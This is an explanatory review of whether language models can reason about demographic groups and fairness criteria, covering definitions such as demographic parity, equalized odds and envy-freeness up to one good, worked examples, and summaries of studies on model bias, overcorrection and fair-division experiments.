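# Can language models reason about demographic groups and fairness criteria without reproducing bias?

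## Protected groups, fairness criteria and the tasks given to language models

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people and what would make that treatment fair. Its standard examples are narrow statistical programs that predict who will repay a loan or reoffend. Large language models, which produce text and computer code from written instructions, now do some of the same work. They rank job applicants, suggest who should get scarce help, and write software that will make such choices later. People often tell them to be fair or to look after a particular group.

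*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a language model to help a health charity decide which women to call. The charity, an Indian non-profit called ARMMAN, sends recorded health advice by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, and has far too few staff to call everyone who might stop listening. A health worker might type "prioritize low-income mothers". The language model turns this instruction into a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and a planning program then chooses which women to call to maximize the score. Behari, Zhang and colleagues built the system around the records of 7,668 mothers enrolled with ARMMAN and tested it only in simulation.

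Somebody has to decide who counts as low-income in the health worker's sentence. The researchers wrote reference formulas by hand to mark the model's attempts. Their formula for "Low Income" gives extra weight to one income bracket, 0 to 5,000. Their formula for "Critical Low Income" gives extra weight to three brackets, including the one for women with no income. Those women get only the ordinary weight under "Low Income". The wider formula is probably closer to what the health worker wants, but her sentence doesn't specify which formula to use, and the choice reorders the call list for every woman enrolled.

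### Deciders, planners and designers

How much a model has to know about groups depends on its task. A decider judges single cases, such as a résumé or a benefit claim. It needs to tell the facts that should affect its decision from those that shouldn't, and these vary by task. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that a lender may want gender kept out of its decisions, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex or whether she is pregnant. Difference awareness is the ability to treat groups differently where a real and relevant difference calls for it. A decider without this ability will make mistakes in medical cases, even if it appears even-handed in lending.

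A planner allocates resources across many people at once. It has to match a phrase such as "low-income" to the right entries in the records and keep track of how large each group is and who loses, because when one mother gets a call, another doesn't. A model that behaves well as a decider won't necessarily behave well as a planner. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models weigh competing claims to scarce resources, found that models favoured ethnic minority claimants when rating people one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking claimants side by side.

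A model acting as a designer writes the rules or code that will make decisions. Its input may include only the names of database columns, with no information about individual people. It therefore has to be able to identify which columns are sensitive or stand in for something sensitive, determine which standard the organisation has to meet, and check the finished code against that standard. Any mistake repeats on every run until someone reads the code and fixes it. The maternal health model is partly a designer because it outputs code, but it belongs with the planners because that code allocates calls among a known population.

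### Proxies and criteria

A model applies some standard of fairness to each of these jobs, even if no one has stated it. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), which compares how models and people judge ways of dividing things, argues that users should be able to see that standard before a model takes on work like benefits triage or scheduling. Showing users the standard requires a name for it, and researchers have named several.

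A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A proxy is a feature that reveals a protected attribute without naming it. Records can easily include proxies. For example, the non-profit ARMMAN doesn't collect caste or religion, but its records list whether a mother speaks Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati or Kannada, and Behari and colleagues describe language as an important sign of ethnicity in the region.

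The simplest rule is fairness through unawareness, which forbids using protected attributes as inputs to a decision. It is also easy to defend in public. Anthis and colleagues recount that when a group of married couples noticed that each wife had a much lower Apple Card limit than her husband, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. That could have been true even though the gap was real. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) attribute the rule's weakness to redundant encodings, meaning that other features predict the protected attribute, so removing it from the inputs may remove very little information about it.

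Unawareness is even harder to achieve with prose, because a text such as a cover letter contains many hints about its writer. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Staab and colleagues in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models easily guessed personal characteristics from Reddit profiles. This is part of Anthis and colleagues' wider argument that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair across all its uses.

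Group criteria look at results instead of inputs. Write A for a person's group, Y for the truth about that person (1 if qualified, 0 if not) and Ŷ for the decision (1 if selected). Demographic parity, which some papers call statistical parity, holds when each group receives the favourable outcome at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The formula requires members of group a and group b to have the same chance of selection. It does not include qualifications.

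Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, brings them in. It holds when the true positive rate (the share of qualified people whom the selector picks) and the false positive rate (the share of unqualified people whom it picks) are each the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

A looser version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition for y = 1. Real selectors seldom meet any of these criteria exactly, so Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, measure a violation as the largest gap between any two groups.

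Individual fairness does without groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, ask that similar people get similar treatment, which they write as a limit on every pair of people x and x′:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different the two people are for the task, M(x) is the set of probabilities that the selector gives person x, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining d. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They considered obtaining such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their scheme.

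### Two groups of 100 applicants

A selector can meet equalized odds without meeting demographic parity. For example, if two groups of 100 applicants compete for 90 places, and group a has 60 qualified people while group b has 30, a perfect selector picks exactly those 90. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in both groups, so it meets equalized odds. But it selects 60% of group a and 30% of group b, a parity gap of 30 percentage points.

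Taking 45 people from each group, best candidates first, achieves parity but no longer satisfies equalized odds. In group a, the selector has to turn away 15 of the 60 qualified people, so the true positive rate falls to 75%. In group b, it takes all 30 qualified people and fills the remaining places with 15 of the 70 unqualified people, a false positive rate of 21%.

| Selector | Picked from a and b | True positive rate in a and b | False positive rate in a and b | Qualified people among the 90 |
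|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60 and 30 | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 90 |
| 45 from each, best first | 45 and 45 | 75% and 100% | 0% and 21% | 75 |
| 45 from each, by lottery | 45 and 45 | 45% and 45% | 45% and 45% | 40 or 41 on average |

The lottery in the last row, whose rates are also averages, meets both criteria, and no better selector can. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, each the same in both groups, as equalized odds requires. The selector then picks a share 0.6t + 0.4f of group a and 0.3t + 0.7f of group b. Parity requires these shares to be equal, so t = f. The selector therefore picks qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, and its choices carry no information about who is qualified.

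Parity also permits a worse selection than the lottery. A selector could take 45 qualified people from group a and 45 unqualified people from group b, and the selection rates would still match. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without ill will, when there is little training data about one of the groups. Individual fairness would rule out both this selection and the best-first version of parity. If lots decide which qualified members of group a miss out, each has a 75% chance of a place, while an equally qualified member of group b is certain of one.

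Parity can still be a reasonable criterion, because the case for equalized odds depends entirely on Y, the record of who is qualified. If the test that found only 30 qualified people in group b was skewed against them, the perfect selector reproduces that skew, whereas parity doesn't depend on the test. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a criterion that uses only the statistics of decisions, outcomes and groups can't distinguish between situations that people might judge quite differently.

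So the instruction "be fair" is ambiguous. Answers of 60 and 30 or 45 and 45 can both be defended, and an evaluator who marks either one wrong is applying a fairness criterion that the instruction didn't specify.

### Where a model's assumptions about groups come from

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, so if the text often pairs "nurse" with "she" and "engineer" with "he", the model learns to predict those pairings. Developers then train it further on example answers and on preferences between answers. This changes what the model writes about demographic groups but doesn't necessarily remove the learned pairings.

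Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and a copy from each stage of training. They had each copy write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after the first stage of further training as before it, 2.8 times as high after the second and 3.1 times as high at the end. Occupational stereotypes persisted despite this shift. In the examples used for the first of those stages, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, which Gadhia and colleagues judge too small a difference to explain the shift. They studied one fairly small model, so the exact figures may not apply to others.

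Further training can also make a bias harder to see. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested how often a model associated "black" rather than "white" with negative things. An unbiased model would do so about half the time. Further training reduced openly biased answers but raised the share in this indirect test from 64.1% to 91.4%. The share fell to 38.5% when the prompt included racial names. The trained model apparently treated an ambiguous "black" as a colour, so it didn't apply any caution about race it had learned.

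### Four ways to fail

When a model's allocation misses the intended criterion, at least four different faults could be responsible, and they need different repairs.

The model may misinterpret the criterion. When asked for equalized odds in the example above, it returns 45 and 45, with the explanation that the odds are now equal. Writing out the formula in the prompt might fix this.

A language model may also understand a fairness criterion but not apply it. For example, it may define equalized odds correctly, then pick a larger share of the qualified people in one group than in the other. An evaluator can't tell from the picks alone whether the model misunderstood the criterion or failed to apply it, so the definition and the decision have to be tested separately. Xian and colleagues report that fairness instructions, meaning text in a prompt that tells a model to be fair, to ignore demographics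 or to meet a named criterion, work inconsistently, and that a user whose instruction fails can do little beyond trial and error. They prefer to have the language model estimate probabilities and a small separate program enforce the criterion.

A model can also fill a gap in an instruction with a stereotype. One command in the maternal health simulation was to give slight preference to women who might be hard to reach for technical reasons. The researchers' formula favoured mothers whose phone belonged to a husband or another family member. One formula from the model, Google's Gemini Pro, also favoured mothers recorded as illiterate. Illiteracy may well be associated with poor access to a phone, but the service sends voice messages, which don't require reading, and the records already included who owned the phone.

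The remaining fault is overcorrection, in which a model counters a bias so strongly that it errs in the opposite direction. In the best-known case, in February 2024, Google's Gemini drew soldiers and political figures of varied race and gender for historical settings where nearly all of them had been men of European descent. In text, the effect can depend on whether the prompt names the group. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models short descriptions of people to rate. The models with further training often favoured marginalised groups, but still leaned towards stereotypes in less explicit tests. The researchers suspect that words such as "trans" trigger a learned politeness, though they did not look inside the models to check.

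Models can overcorrect for bias against some groups but not others. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 models make hiring decisions across 177 occupations. In the pooled results for models with further training, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely than otherwise identical white candidates, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than otherwise identical candidates without a disability.

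## Tests of abstract fairness reasoning in dividing goods

A model that selects too few disabled candidates may have learned a stereotype about disability, or it may apply a poor standard of fairness to everyone. Researchers can separate these explanations by removing identities from the task. They give the model a list of objects and a few people called Person 1, Person 2 and so on, state how much each person values each object, and ask for a fair division. The prompt contains no mention of race, sex or age and no proxy for them, so a lopsided answer must come from the model's standard of fairness or its arithmetic rather than from stereotypes about groups.

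Economists and computer scientists both study such problems in the field of fair division. The field's criteria protect individuals, whereas demographic parity and equalized odds compare groups.

### Criteria for dividing goods

Suppose n people divide a set M of indivisible goods, such as heirlooms. Person i values a set of goods S at vᵢ(S), which is assumed to be the sum of that person's values for the goods in S. The set of goods person i receives is their bundle, Aᵢ.

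A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of people i and j

Sometimes no division can meet this condition. *FAIRFORMER* (2026), which presents a neural network for dividing goods, gives the simplest case: one valuable item and two claimants. Researchers therefore often use a weaker condition, envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). It allows person i to envy person j as long as removing some single good g from j's bundle would end the envy:

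vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ \ {g}) for some good g in Aⱼ

An EF1 division always exists in problems like these, and people can easily find one by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining good.

Proportionality requires each person to receive at least 1/n of the total value, by that person's own valuation: vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n. Every envy-free division is also proportional, because a bundle worth at least as much as each of the others is worth at least the average.

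Social welfare is the sum of everyone's value for what they receive, v₁(A₁) + … + vₙ(Aₙ), whereas the envy conditions use only one person's values at a time. This sum is one of several formulas, called social welfare functions, that planners also use to choose between policies.

For example, suppose three identical goods are worth 10 each to Person 1 and 6 each to Person 2. Giving all three to Person 1 yields the highest possible welfare, 30. Person 2 gets nothing and would value Person 1's bundle at 12 even with one good removed, so the division fails EF1. Giving two goods to Person 1 and one to Person 2 yields 20 + 6 = 26. Person 2 envies Person 1's bundle, which is worth 12 to them, but removing one good lowers its value to 6, the same as their own, so this division meets EF1. It isn't proportional, because Person 2 gets less than 9, half of what all three goods are worth to them, but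 no division of three identical goods between two people can be proportional.

An EF1 score measures how close a division comes to being envy-free up to one good. It is the largest α, up to 1, for which vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ α · vᵢ(Aⱼ \ {g}) for every pair of people i and j. Here vᵢ is the value i places on a share, Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the two people's shares, and g is the good whose removal from j's share most reduces its value to i.

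| Goods to Persons 1 and 2 | Social welfare | Share of highest possible welfare | EF1 score | Product of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 30 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | 26 | 87% | 100% | 120 |
| 1 and 2 | 22 | 73% | 100% | 120 |
| 0 and 3 | 18 | 60% | 0% | 0 |

The last column is the Nash welfare. An algorithm that picks a division with the highest product always satisfies EF1, and it gives everyone something when that is possible. Here 2–1 and 1–2 tie for the highest product, so it could pick either. Doubling all of one person's values would double every product in the column, so the scale of a person's values doesn't affect the choice. Social welfare does favour Person 1, whose values are larger. That makes sense if the values are, for example, the days of illness that each dose would prevent. But if the two people made up their own scales, a 10 from one and a 6 from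 the other don't show who would benefit more.

### Models as allocators

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) gave tens of thousands of such problems to three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The companies have since released much stronger models. A typical problem had five people and 15 goods. The researchers generated each person's values for the goods so that people tended to want the same ones and some people's totals were higher than others'. They could adjust the size of that gap. The default prompt asked for a fair allocation and didn't define "fair".

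| Allocator | EF1 score | Envy-freeness score | Proportionality score | Share of highest possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 13% | 20% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 15% | 22% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 8% | 12% | 94% |
| Nash welfare algorithm | 100% | 67% | 81% | 86% |

These are average scores, not shares of problems solved. An EF1 score of 35% means that someone valued their own bundle at about a third of an envied bundle, even after the best good was removed from the envied one. The Nash algorithm had no such shortfall, and its welfare scores were only 6 to 8 percentage points lower than the models'. As the gap between people's totals widened, the models' EF1 scores fell fast while their welfare scores stayed high, whereas the algorithm's welfare scores fell instead.

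Cookson and colleagues conclude that models asked to be fair put welfare first. The divisions fit that conclusion, but the models may have chosen them because they were easier to find, not because they preferred welfare. The prompt told the models to return only the final assignment, without reasoning. Giving each good to whoever values it most takes one comparison per good, whereas EF1 requires keeping track of every bundle, which is hard without writing out the steps. Claude and Gemini achieved higher welfare when the researchers listed the values good by good, so that everyone's values for a good appeared together. The models also didn't always maximize welfare. When there were as many goods as people, they were more likely to give everyone the same number of goods, even where that was inefficient.

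Newer models have the same tendency in a different task. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model handed out jobs one at a time to 12 recipients with code names. The recipients were smaller language models of differing ability, and each job counted as a benefit to whichever one got it. The paper measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means equal shares. Random assignment scored 0.82. The 20 tested models scored between 0.42, for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, and 0.64.

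Shi and colleagues call this a utilitarian orientation, but the models were not very good at achieving efficiency. A simple rule that chose among the recipients with the best record so far scored 122 on efficiency, and no model scored above 70. This was partly because several leading models relied more on the recipients' public ratings than on their actual performance. These ratings came from a chatbot leaderboard, so a model could probably tell that the recipients were programs, and it might treat people differently.

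Limiting the models to one sentence of reasoning made their allocations less equal. DeepSeek-V3's score, for instance, fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Cookson and colleagues banned reasoning in their experiments, which may therefore have made the models they tested seem less sensitive to envy than they would have with reasoning.

### Equal shares

People often want everyone to end up equally well off, which neither envy-freeness nor welfare captures. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared people with models on ten small problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe. It tested the same three 2024 models and Meta's Llama 3 70B, and posed each problem 100 times.

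One of the problems has three people, three goods and 5 units of money:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person takes the good with their own number and Person 2 also takes the money, everyone ends up with 45. Of the human respondents, 55% proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it 8% of the time, Gemini 2%, and Claude and Llama never. The division isn't envy-free, since Person 3 would rather have good 1, but most of the human respondents evidently found it acceptable.

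The models returned envy-free divisions much more often than equal ones. Across the ten problems, 51% of Claude's answers were envy-free, against 44% of people's. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged an envy-freeness score of 15% in the larger experiment. The size of the problems probably explains most of the difference. The ten problems had between three and six goods, and the allocator could throw goods away. Claude tended to give each person one item they valued highly and discard the rest where necessary, which often leaves nobody envious. With 15 goods and no discarding, giving each good to whoever values it most can leave a person with almost nothing. Hosseini and Khanna found such greedy procedures in the models' explanations, along with errors in comparing values.

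Two of the models could pick out an equal division that they failed to produce. Given a menu of four or five divisions, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never picked it. So the fact that GPT-4o and Claude rarely produced equal divisions isn't good evidence that they reject equality, because they may not have carried out the search needed to find one.

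### The word "fair" and the formula

Users can name a different standard if they don't want the model's default. Cookson and colleagues compared three ways of stating the goal, using problems with five people and 15 goods. In the default prompt, they asked for a fair allocation. In the second, they introduced EF1 as a fairness criterion, defined it mathematically and asked for an allocation that met it. In the third, they presented the same condition as a puzzle about sorting numbers into sets, without mentioning fairness, people or goods.

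Naming and defining EF1 raised all three models' EF1 scores, but the scores still fell as the gap between people's totals widened. The models apparently kept trading EF1 against welfare, although they hadn't been asked to consider welfare. With the pure puzzle, GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores stayed steady as the gap widened, but Claude's still fell. Cookson and colleagues suggest that the word "fair" leads a model to mix the stated criterion with its prior notion of fairness, and they recommend stating the criterion as a mathematical objective without that word.

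The advice is sensible, but the puzzle removed both the word "fair" and the story about sharing goods, so either change could have made the difference. The benefit was also limited, since all three prompts produced worse EF1 scores as the number of people grew.

The result also depends on the problems tested. An earlier draft of the study, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah's *Don’t Try This at Home*, used a random number from 0 to 10 for every value, so people's totals were similar and welfare conflicted less with EF1. EF1 scores were much higher, and asking Claude or Gemini explicitly for EF1 was not clearly better than asking for fairness. That draft didn't include the pure puzzle. A user whose criterion rarely conflicts with welfare may therefore gain little from stating it.

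Giving a model a persona works less well than giving it a formula. Hosseini and Khanna used prompts that told the model it cared about a particular kind of fairness. When the persona was meant to minimize inequality, GPT-4o returned a division that did so about 17% of the time, and the other models hardly ever did. Personas focused on envy-freeness or on the worst-off person worked better for GPT-4o and Claude, but still less than half the time.

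A model doesn't have to divide the goods itself when a known algorithm can do it. Cookson and colleagues suggest that the model could infer people's preferences from their descriptions, for example by noticing that two items are substitutes, and pass those preferences as numbers to a standard algorithm. Xian and colleagues' method for group criteria splits the work in a similar way.

### Models judging their own share

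*Fair Like Us?* put models in the position of someone who receives a share. Its human answers come from 150 people surveyed by Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*. Each person imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and judged ten shares. For each model, the researchers simulated 150 participants, each given the same questions in the same order as one of the humans.

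One of the five treatments showed participants only their own bundle and asked whether it was acceptable. The other four showed every bundle. They differed in whether participants also learned how the other pirates valued the bundles, and in whether participants were asked about acceptability or offered a swap with another pirate. Declining a swap counted as judging the share fair.

Several of the models were newer than those in the allocation experiments, and the latest was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. The table shows how often people and three of the models judged a share fair. In the EF1 row, the participant always envied somebody.

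| What the division guaranteed | Humans | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | 81% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Proportionality | 66% | 64% | 48% | 47% |
| EF1 | 39% | 22% | 5% | 4% |

People and models ranked the criteria in the same order, but the models distinguished between them much more sharply. The wording of the question explains some of this difference. With every bundle visible, people judged 73% of shares fair when asked whether the share was acceptable, but only 31% when they could swap. GPT-5.6-Terra judged 30% and 26% fair, respectively. People seem to accept shares that they would swap if they could, while GPT-5.6-Terra mostly doesn't.

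The models' individual answers matched those of the paired human 55% to 67% of the time. On a held-out set of questions, always giving the most common human answer would have matched about 81% of the time, so disagreement among people explains part of the shortfall. Bigger models did no better. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, scored highest, and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, scored lowest. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 61%.

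The researchers also trained two models on 1,190 of the human answers. Phi-4's agreement on the held-out questions rose from 46% to 73%, but it achieved this by answering "yes" to every question about whether a share was acceptable when all the bundles were visible. It had learned which answer was common and no longer distinguished good shares from bad ones. Gemma 3, a Google model, fell from 56% to 50% and did far worse on the swap questions. *Fair Like Us?* attributes these results to the small amount of human data and doesn't rule out that training could work with more.

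Matching people's judgments isn't obviously the right goal, since the participants came mostly from the United States and Canada, and a model that applies one strict rule is at least predictable. But strictness can be a problem when goods can't be split, because an exactly fair division often doesn't exist. A model negotiating for someone might turn down a deal that the person would have accepted.

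### Why allocators and recipients differ

Models gave up envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) for welfare when they allocated goods, but favoured envy-freeness more than people did when they were recipients. These results are compatible because a recipient can favour envy-freeness without caring about fairness. A share is envy-free exactly when its holder values no other bundle more, so a purely selfish recipient would accept every envy-free share and object to most others.

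The swap results support this reading. When it could see everyone's values, GPT-5.6-Terra made 99% of the available swaps that benefited only itself, compared with 72% for people. It made 85% of the available swaps that left both sides at least as well off, compared with 48% for people. It never made a swap that helped another pirate but left itself worse off, while people did so 17% of the time. Most models behaved similarly, although DeepSeek-R1 made selfish swaps less often than people.

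The simplest explanation for the results in both roles is that the models look for the largest number they are given. An allocator that gives each good to the person who values it most achieves high welfare, while a recipient that compares bundles by their value to itself demands envy-freeness. The models don't treat EF1 as good enough in either role. The 2024 allocators scored 17% to 36% on it, and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 4% of the shares that met only EF1.

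The allocator also has the harder task. A recipient compares four totals, while an allocator dividing 15 goods among five people has about 30 billion options. This difficulty matters less for models that can reason at length or run code, so more recent models might well score higher on EF1 if someone repeated the allocation experiment. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by asking the same model both to divide a set of goods and to judge its own share.

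### What unnamed people leave out

EF1 does not measure fairness between groups. Suppose 100 pairs of people, each with one member from group a and one from group b, divide three identical goods per pair. If the member of group a always gets two goods, every division meets EF1, but group a gets 200 goods in total and group b gets 100. A model could divide goods this way because of a stereotype and still get a perfect EF1 score. A swap test would reveal the bias, because exchanging the two people's group labels would move the extra good to the other person.

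Anonymous tests show that a group can receive less even when the allocator applies no stereotype. If members of a group tend to have lower recorded benefits, like Person 2, whose benefit is 6 per good, an allocator that maximizes welfare will give them less even if it never learns who belongs to the group. Whether that is unfair depends on why their recorded benefits are lower.

In these tests the researchers supply figures for how much each person would benefit. A model sorting real applications for help would have to estimate this from a description, and a stereotype could bias the estimate. The criteria also leave out need, merit and past disadvantage, which are often the reasons for treating groups differently.

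Changing the story around the numbers may affect which divisions a model accepts. Cookson and colleagues found almost no difference between dividing objects among people, heirlooms among siblings and machines among corporate teams. In *Fair Like Us?*, the models acting as recipients were also mostly stable, with some exceptions. When Phi-4 could see only its own bundle, it accepted every proportional share of pirates' treasure, but only 27% when the same numbers described disaster supplies for refugees. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accepting in the refugee story, where its acceptance of shares one good short of proportional rose from 8% to 38%. The items also changed, from treasure to tents and blankets, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the word "refugee" from that of the supplies.

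## Theory and prediction tests of group fairness

Demographic parity and equalized odds require a record of each person's group, which anonymous tests leave out. Researchers have asked whether a language model can meet such criteria even in principle, and have measured how well models do on narrow tasks such as predicting who will repay a debt.

### The impossibility argument

Some fairness criteria conflict, as demographic parity and equalized odds did in the example of the 90 places. Anthis and colleagues go further, arguing that a general-purpose language model can't meet even one serious criterion across all its uses. They examine each of the field's frameworks. Some of their objections are logical, and others concern practical difficulties that better tools might reduce.

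Anthis and colleagues object to fairness through unawareness mostly on practical grounds. The rule suits tables, where a lender can delete the gender column before training a model. Language models learn from prose, and deleting a protected attribute from prose damages it. In one example, Alice, who grew up in Portugal, finds a trip to South America easy. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" leaves the reader unable to guess that Alice went to Brazil. Spanish and German mark gender in their nouns, so gender-neutral text in those languages might need new words. Outsiders also couldn't confirm the deletions, because developers publish too little about their training data.

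This shows that a model will know about gender in general, but not that it knows the gender of a particular loan applicant. A lender can leave the applicant's gender out of the prompt, but the rest of the application may still reveal it, as Hardt and colleagues warned.

The logical core of the objection to group criteria is that a selection rate depends on the population as well as the selector. Suppose a fixed selector accepts applications of type x and rejects applications of type z. In a town where everyone in group a sends x and everyone in group b sends z, it accepts all of group a and none of group b. In another town, where both groups send the same mix, it achieves parity. Only selectors that ignore the application, such as a lottery, achieve parity in every possible town.

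Anthis and colleagues rely here on a more general result by Lechner and colleagues. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that designers who recode data to make later decisions fair can't guarantee fairness without access to the data distribution on which it will be assessed. For equalized odds, they also need the true outcomes for a sample of cases.

A county that uses a program to predict reoffending can check it against its own defendants. A chatbot's developer has no comparable population to check against, because users bring it tasks from everywhere and its training text isn't a record of a defined group of people. This part of the argument describes a practical obstacle, which disappears when a model is restricted to one task in one place.

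Individual fairness requires a measure of similarity between people, and a general-purpose model would need a separate measure for every task a user might bring. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if their protected attribute had been different, so it depends on a causal account of what else would have changed. Anthis and colleagues doubt that one model could handle all these contexts, but they don't prove that it couldn't.

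A fair representation is an internal encoding that keeps useful information about a person but removes the protected attribute. The best-known attempt used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the embedding for "computer programmer" was closer to "he" and the one for "homemaker" was closer to "she", and they removed the he–she direction. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that such repairs mostly hid the bias, because words with similar gender stereotypes stayed close together.

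Even a perfect repair would not suit every task. A lender may want an encoding without gender, but a person who wants help with an email about a dispute between a man and a woman needs the model to keep it. No single fixed encoding can do both, and one that removed all information that is sensitive in any task would leave the model little to use. A model could in principle ignore gender when judging loans and keep it for other tasks, but Anthis and colleagues consider this infeasible with current methods.

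Fairness guarantees don't carry over when developers chain programs together, a point that Anthis and colleagues take from Dwork and Ilvento. Suppose an applicant has to pass two screening programs, each of which passes half of each group. If the programs pass the same half of group a but opposite halves of group b, half of group a gets through and nobody from group b does.

These arguments rule out certifying a useful model as fair in every use. They don't settle whether, or how closely, a model can meet one chosen criterion for one task in a known population. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't develop their claims mathematically and that new frameworks might avoid the problems.

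They propose that developers share data on how people use the models, so that outsiders can test realistic cases. They also want evaluators to tie each test to a real use and a specific harm, since trick questions about gendered pronouns reveal little about uses such as lending. Because nobody can study every combination of population, task and attribute by hand, they suggest that AI systems could write test cases, grade answers and enforce a fairness standard on another model's output. They warn, however, that a model enforcing the standard could compound its own blind spots.

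### One case at a time

Restricting the task solves only part of the problem. Researchers and developers often send a language model one case per prompt, but a group criterion such as demographic parity is a property of many decisions, so a single acceptance can't meet or violate it.

In the example of the 90 places, achieving parity meant turning away 15 of the 60 qualified people in group a. Suppose a model sees one of those 60 people and is told to ensure parity. The right answer depends on how many people applied from each group, how many of them are qualified and whom the model has accepted so far, but the prompt contains none of this. If each group instead had 45 qualified members, the model should accept her.

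Conventional programs also judge one case at a time, but they can meet group criteria because someone set their cut-offs after looking at the whole population. A language model given only an instruction has no such cut-off, so someone has to show it many cases together or correct its answers afterwards. Rules about individuals are easier to follow, since a model can try to ignore an applicant's sex without knowing anything about the other applicants.

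### Fairness rules with batches of people

In *Few-Shot Fairness*, Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024) showed models 12 people at a time. They have since rewritten the study around newer models, namely Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral Small. They report that Atwood and colleagues had earlier used the same prompt for each person separately and found fairness instructions largely ineffective for group criteria.

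Language models can give answers that match fairness criteria. In a preliminary conversation, Chhikara and colleagues asked GPT-5 what share of New York police stops should involve Black people, who made up about 23% of residents but 53% of stops in 2011. It answered 23%, which is consistent with demographic parity. When they asked about recruitment, it answered that protected attributes shouldn't causally influence the decision.

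The main experiment used three datasets. The models had to predict whether people in US census records earned more than $50,000, whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and whether law schools had admitted applicants. Each prompt defined a fairness criterion and included an instruction to meet it. A person's position in the list can affect the answer, so the researchers shuffled each batch five times and took a majority vote. Some prompts were few-shot, meaning they included worked examples. The researchers changed some of the labels in these examples so that both groups had the same success rate.

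Naming a group criterion in the prompt raised the fairness score in all 72 comparisons with prompts that named none. When the prompt contained no examples, the average score rose from 0.61 to 0.66 on the census data, from 0.46 to 0.56 on the defendants and from 0.46 to 0.54 on the law school applicants. Asking the model to review its answers added about 0.04 on average.

These scores are less impressive than they look because a batch could easily pass by chance. Each batch had six people from each group, and it passed if the groups' selection rates differed by no more than 20 percentage points, or at most one person. Tossing a coin for each of the 12 people would pass about 61% of the time. When the prompt named a group criterion, the models' average accuracy without examples also fell from 68% to about 58%, closer to the 50% expected from guessing, since half the people in each batch had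 the positive outcome.

The criteria did not require this loss. Each group had three people with the positive outcome and three without it, so a perfect predictor would have met all four group criteria at once. The models apparently evened out the numbers without much regard to who actually had the positive outcome. Mistral Small had the highest fairness score on the census data, 0.79, but its other scores suggest that it predicted a high income for very few people, which would keep both groups' rates low and therefore close together.

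The score also used only selection rates, even when the prompt asked for equalized odds. If a model picked the three high-earning men and the three low-earning women, the batch would pass. Chhikara and colleagues didn't report results for the same prompts with one person at a time, so it isn't clear how much batching helped.

Models scored close to 1.0 on rules about individuals, and reached 1.0 in every case after reviewing their answers. Each test prompt included a person and a copy of that person with the protected attribute changed or removed. A model that sees both can easily give them the same answer, but it would not have such a copy when assessing a real applicant.

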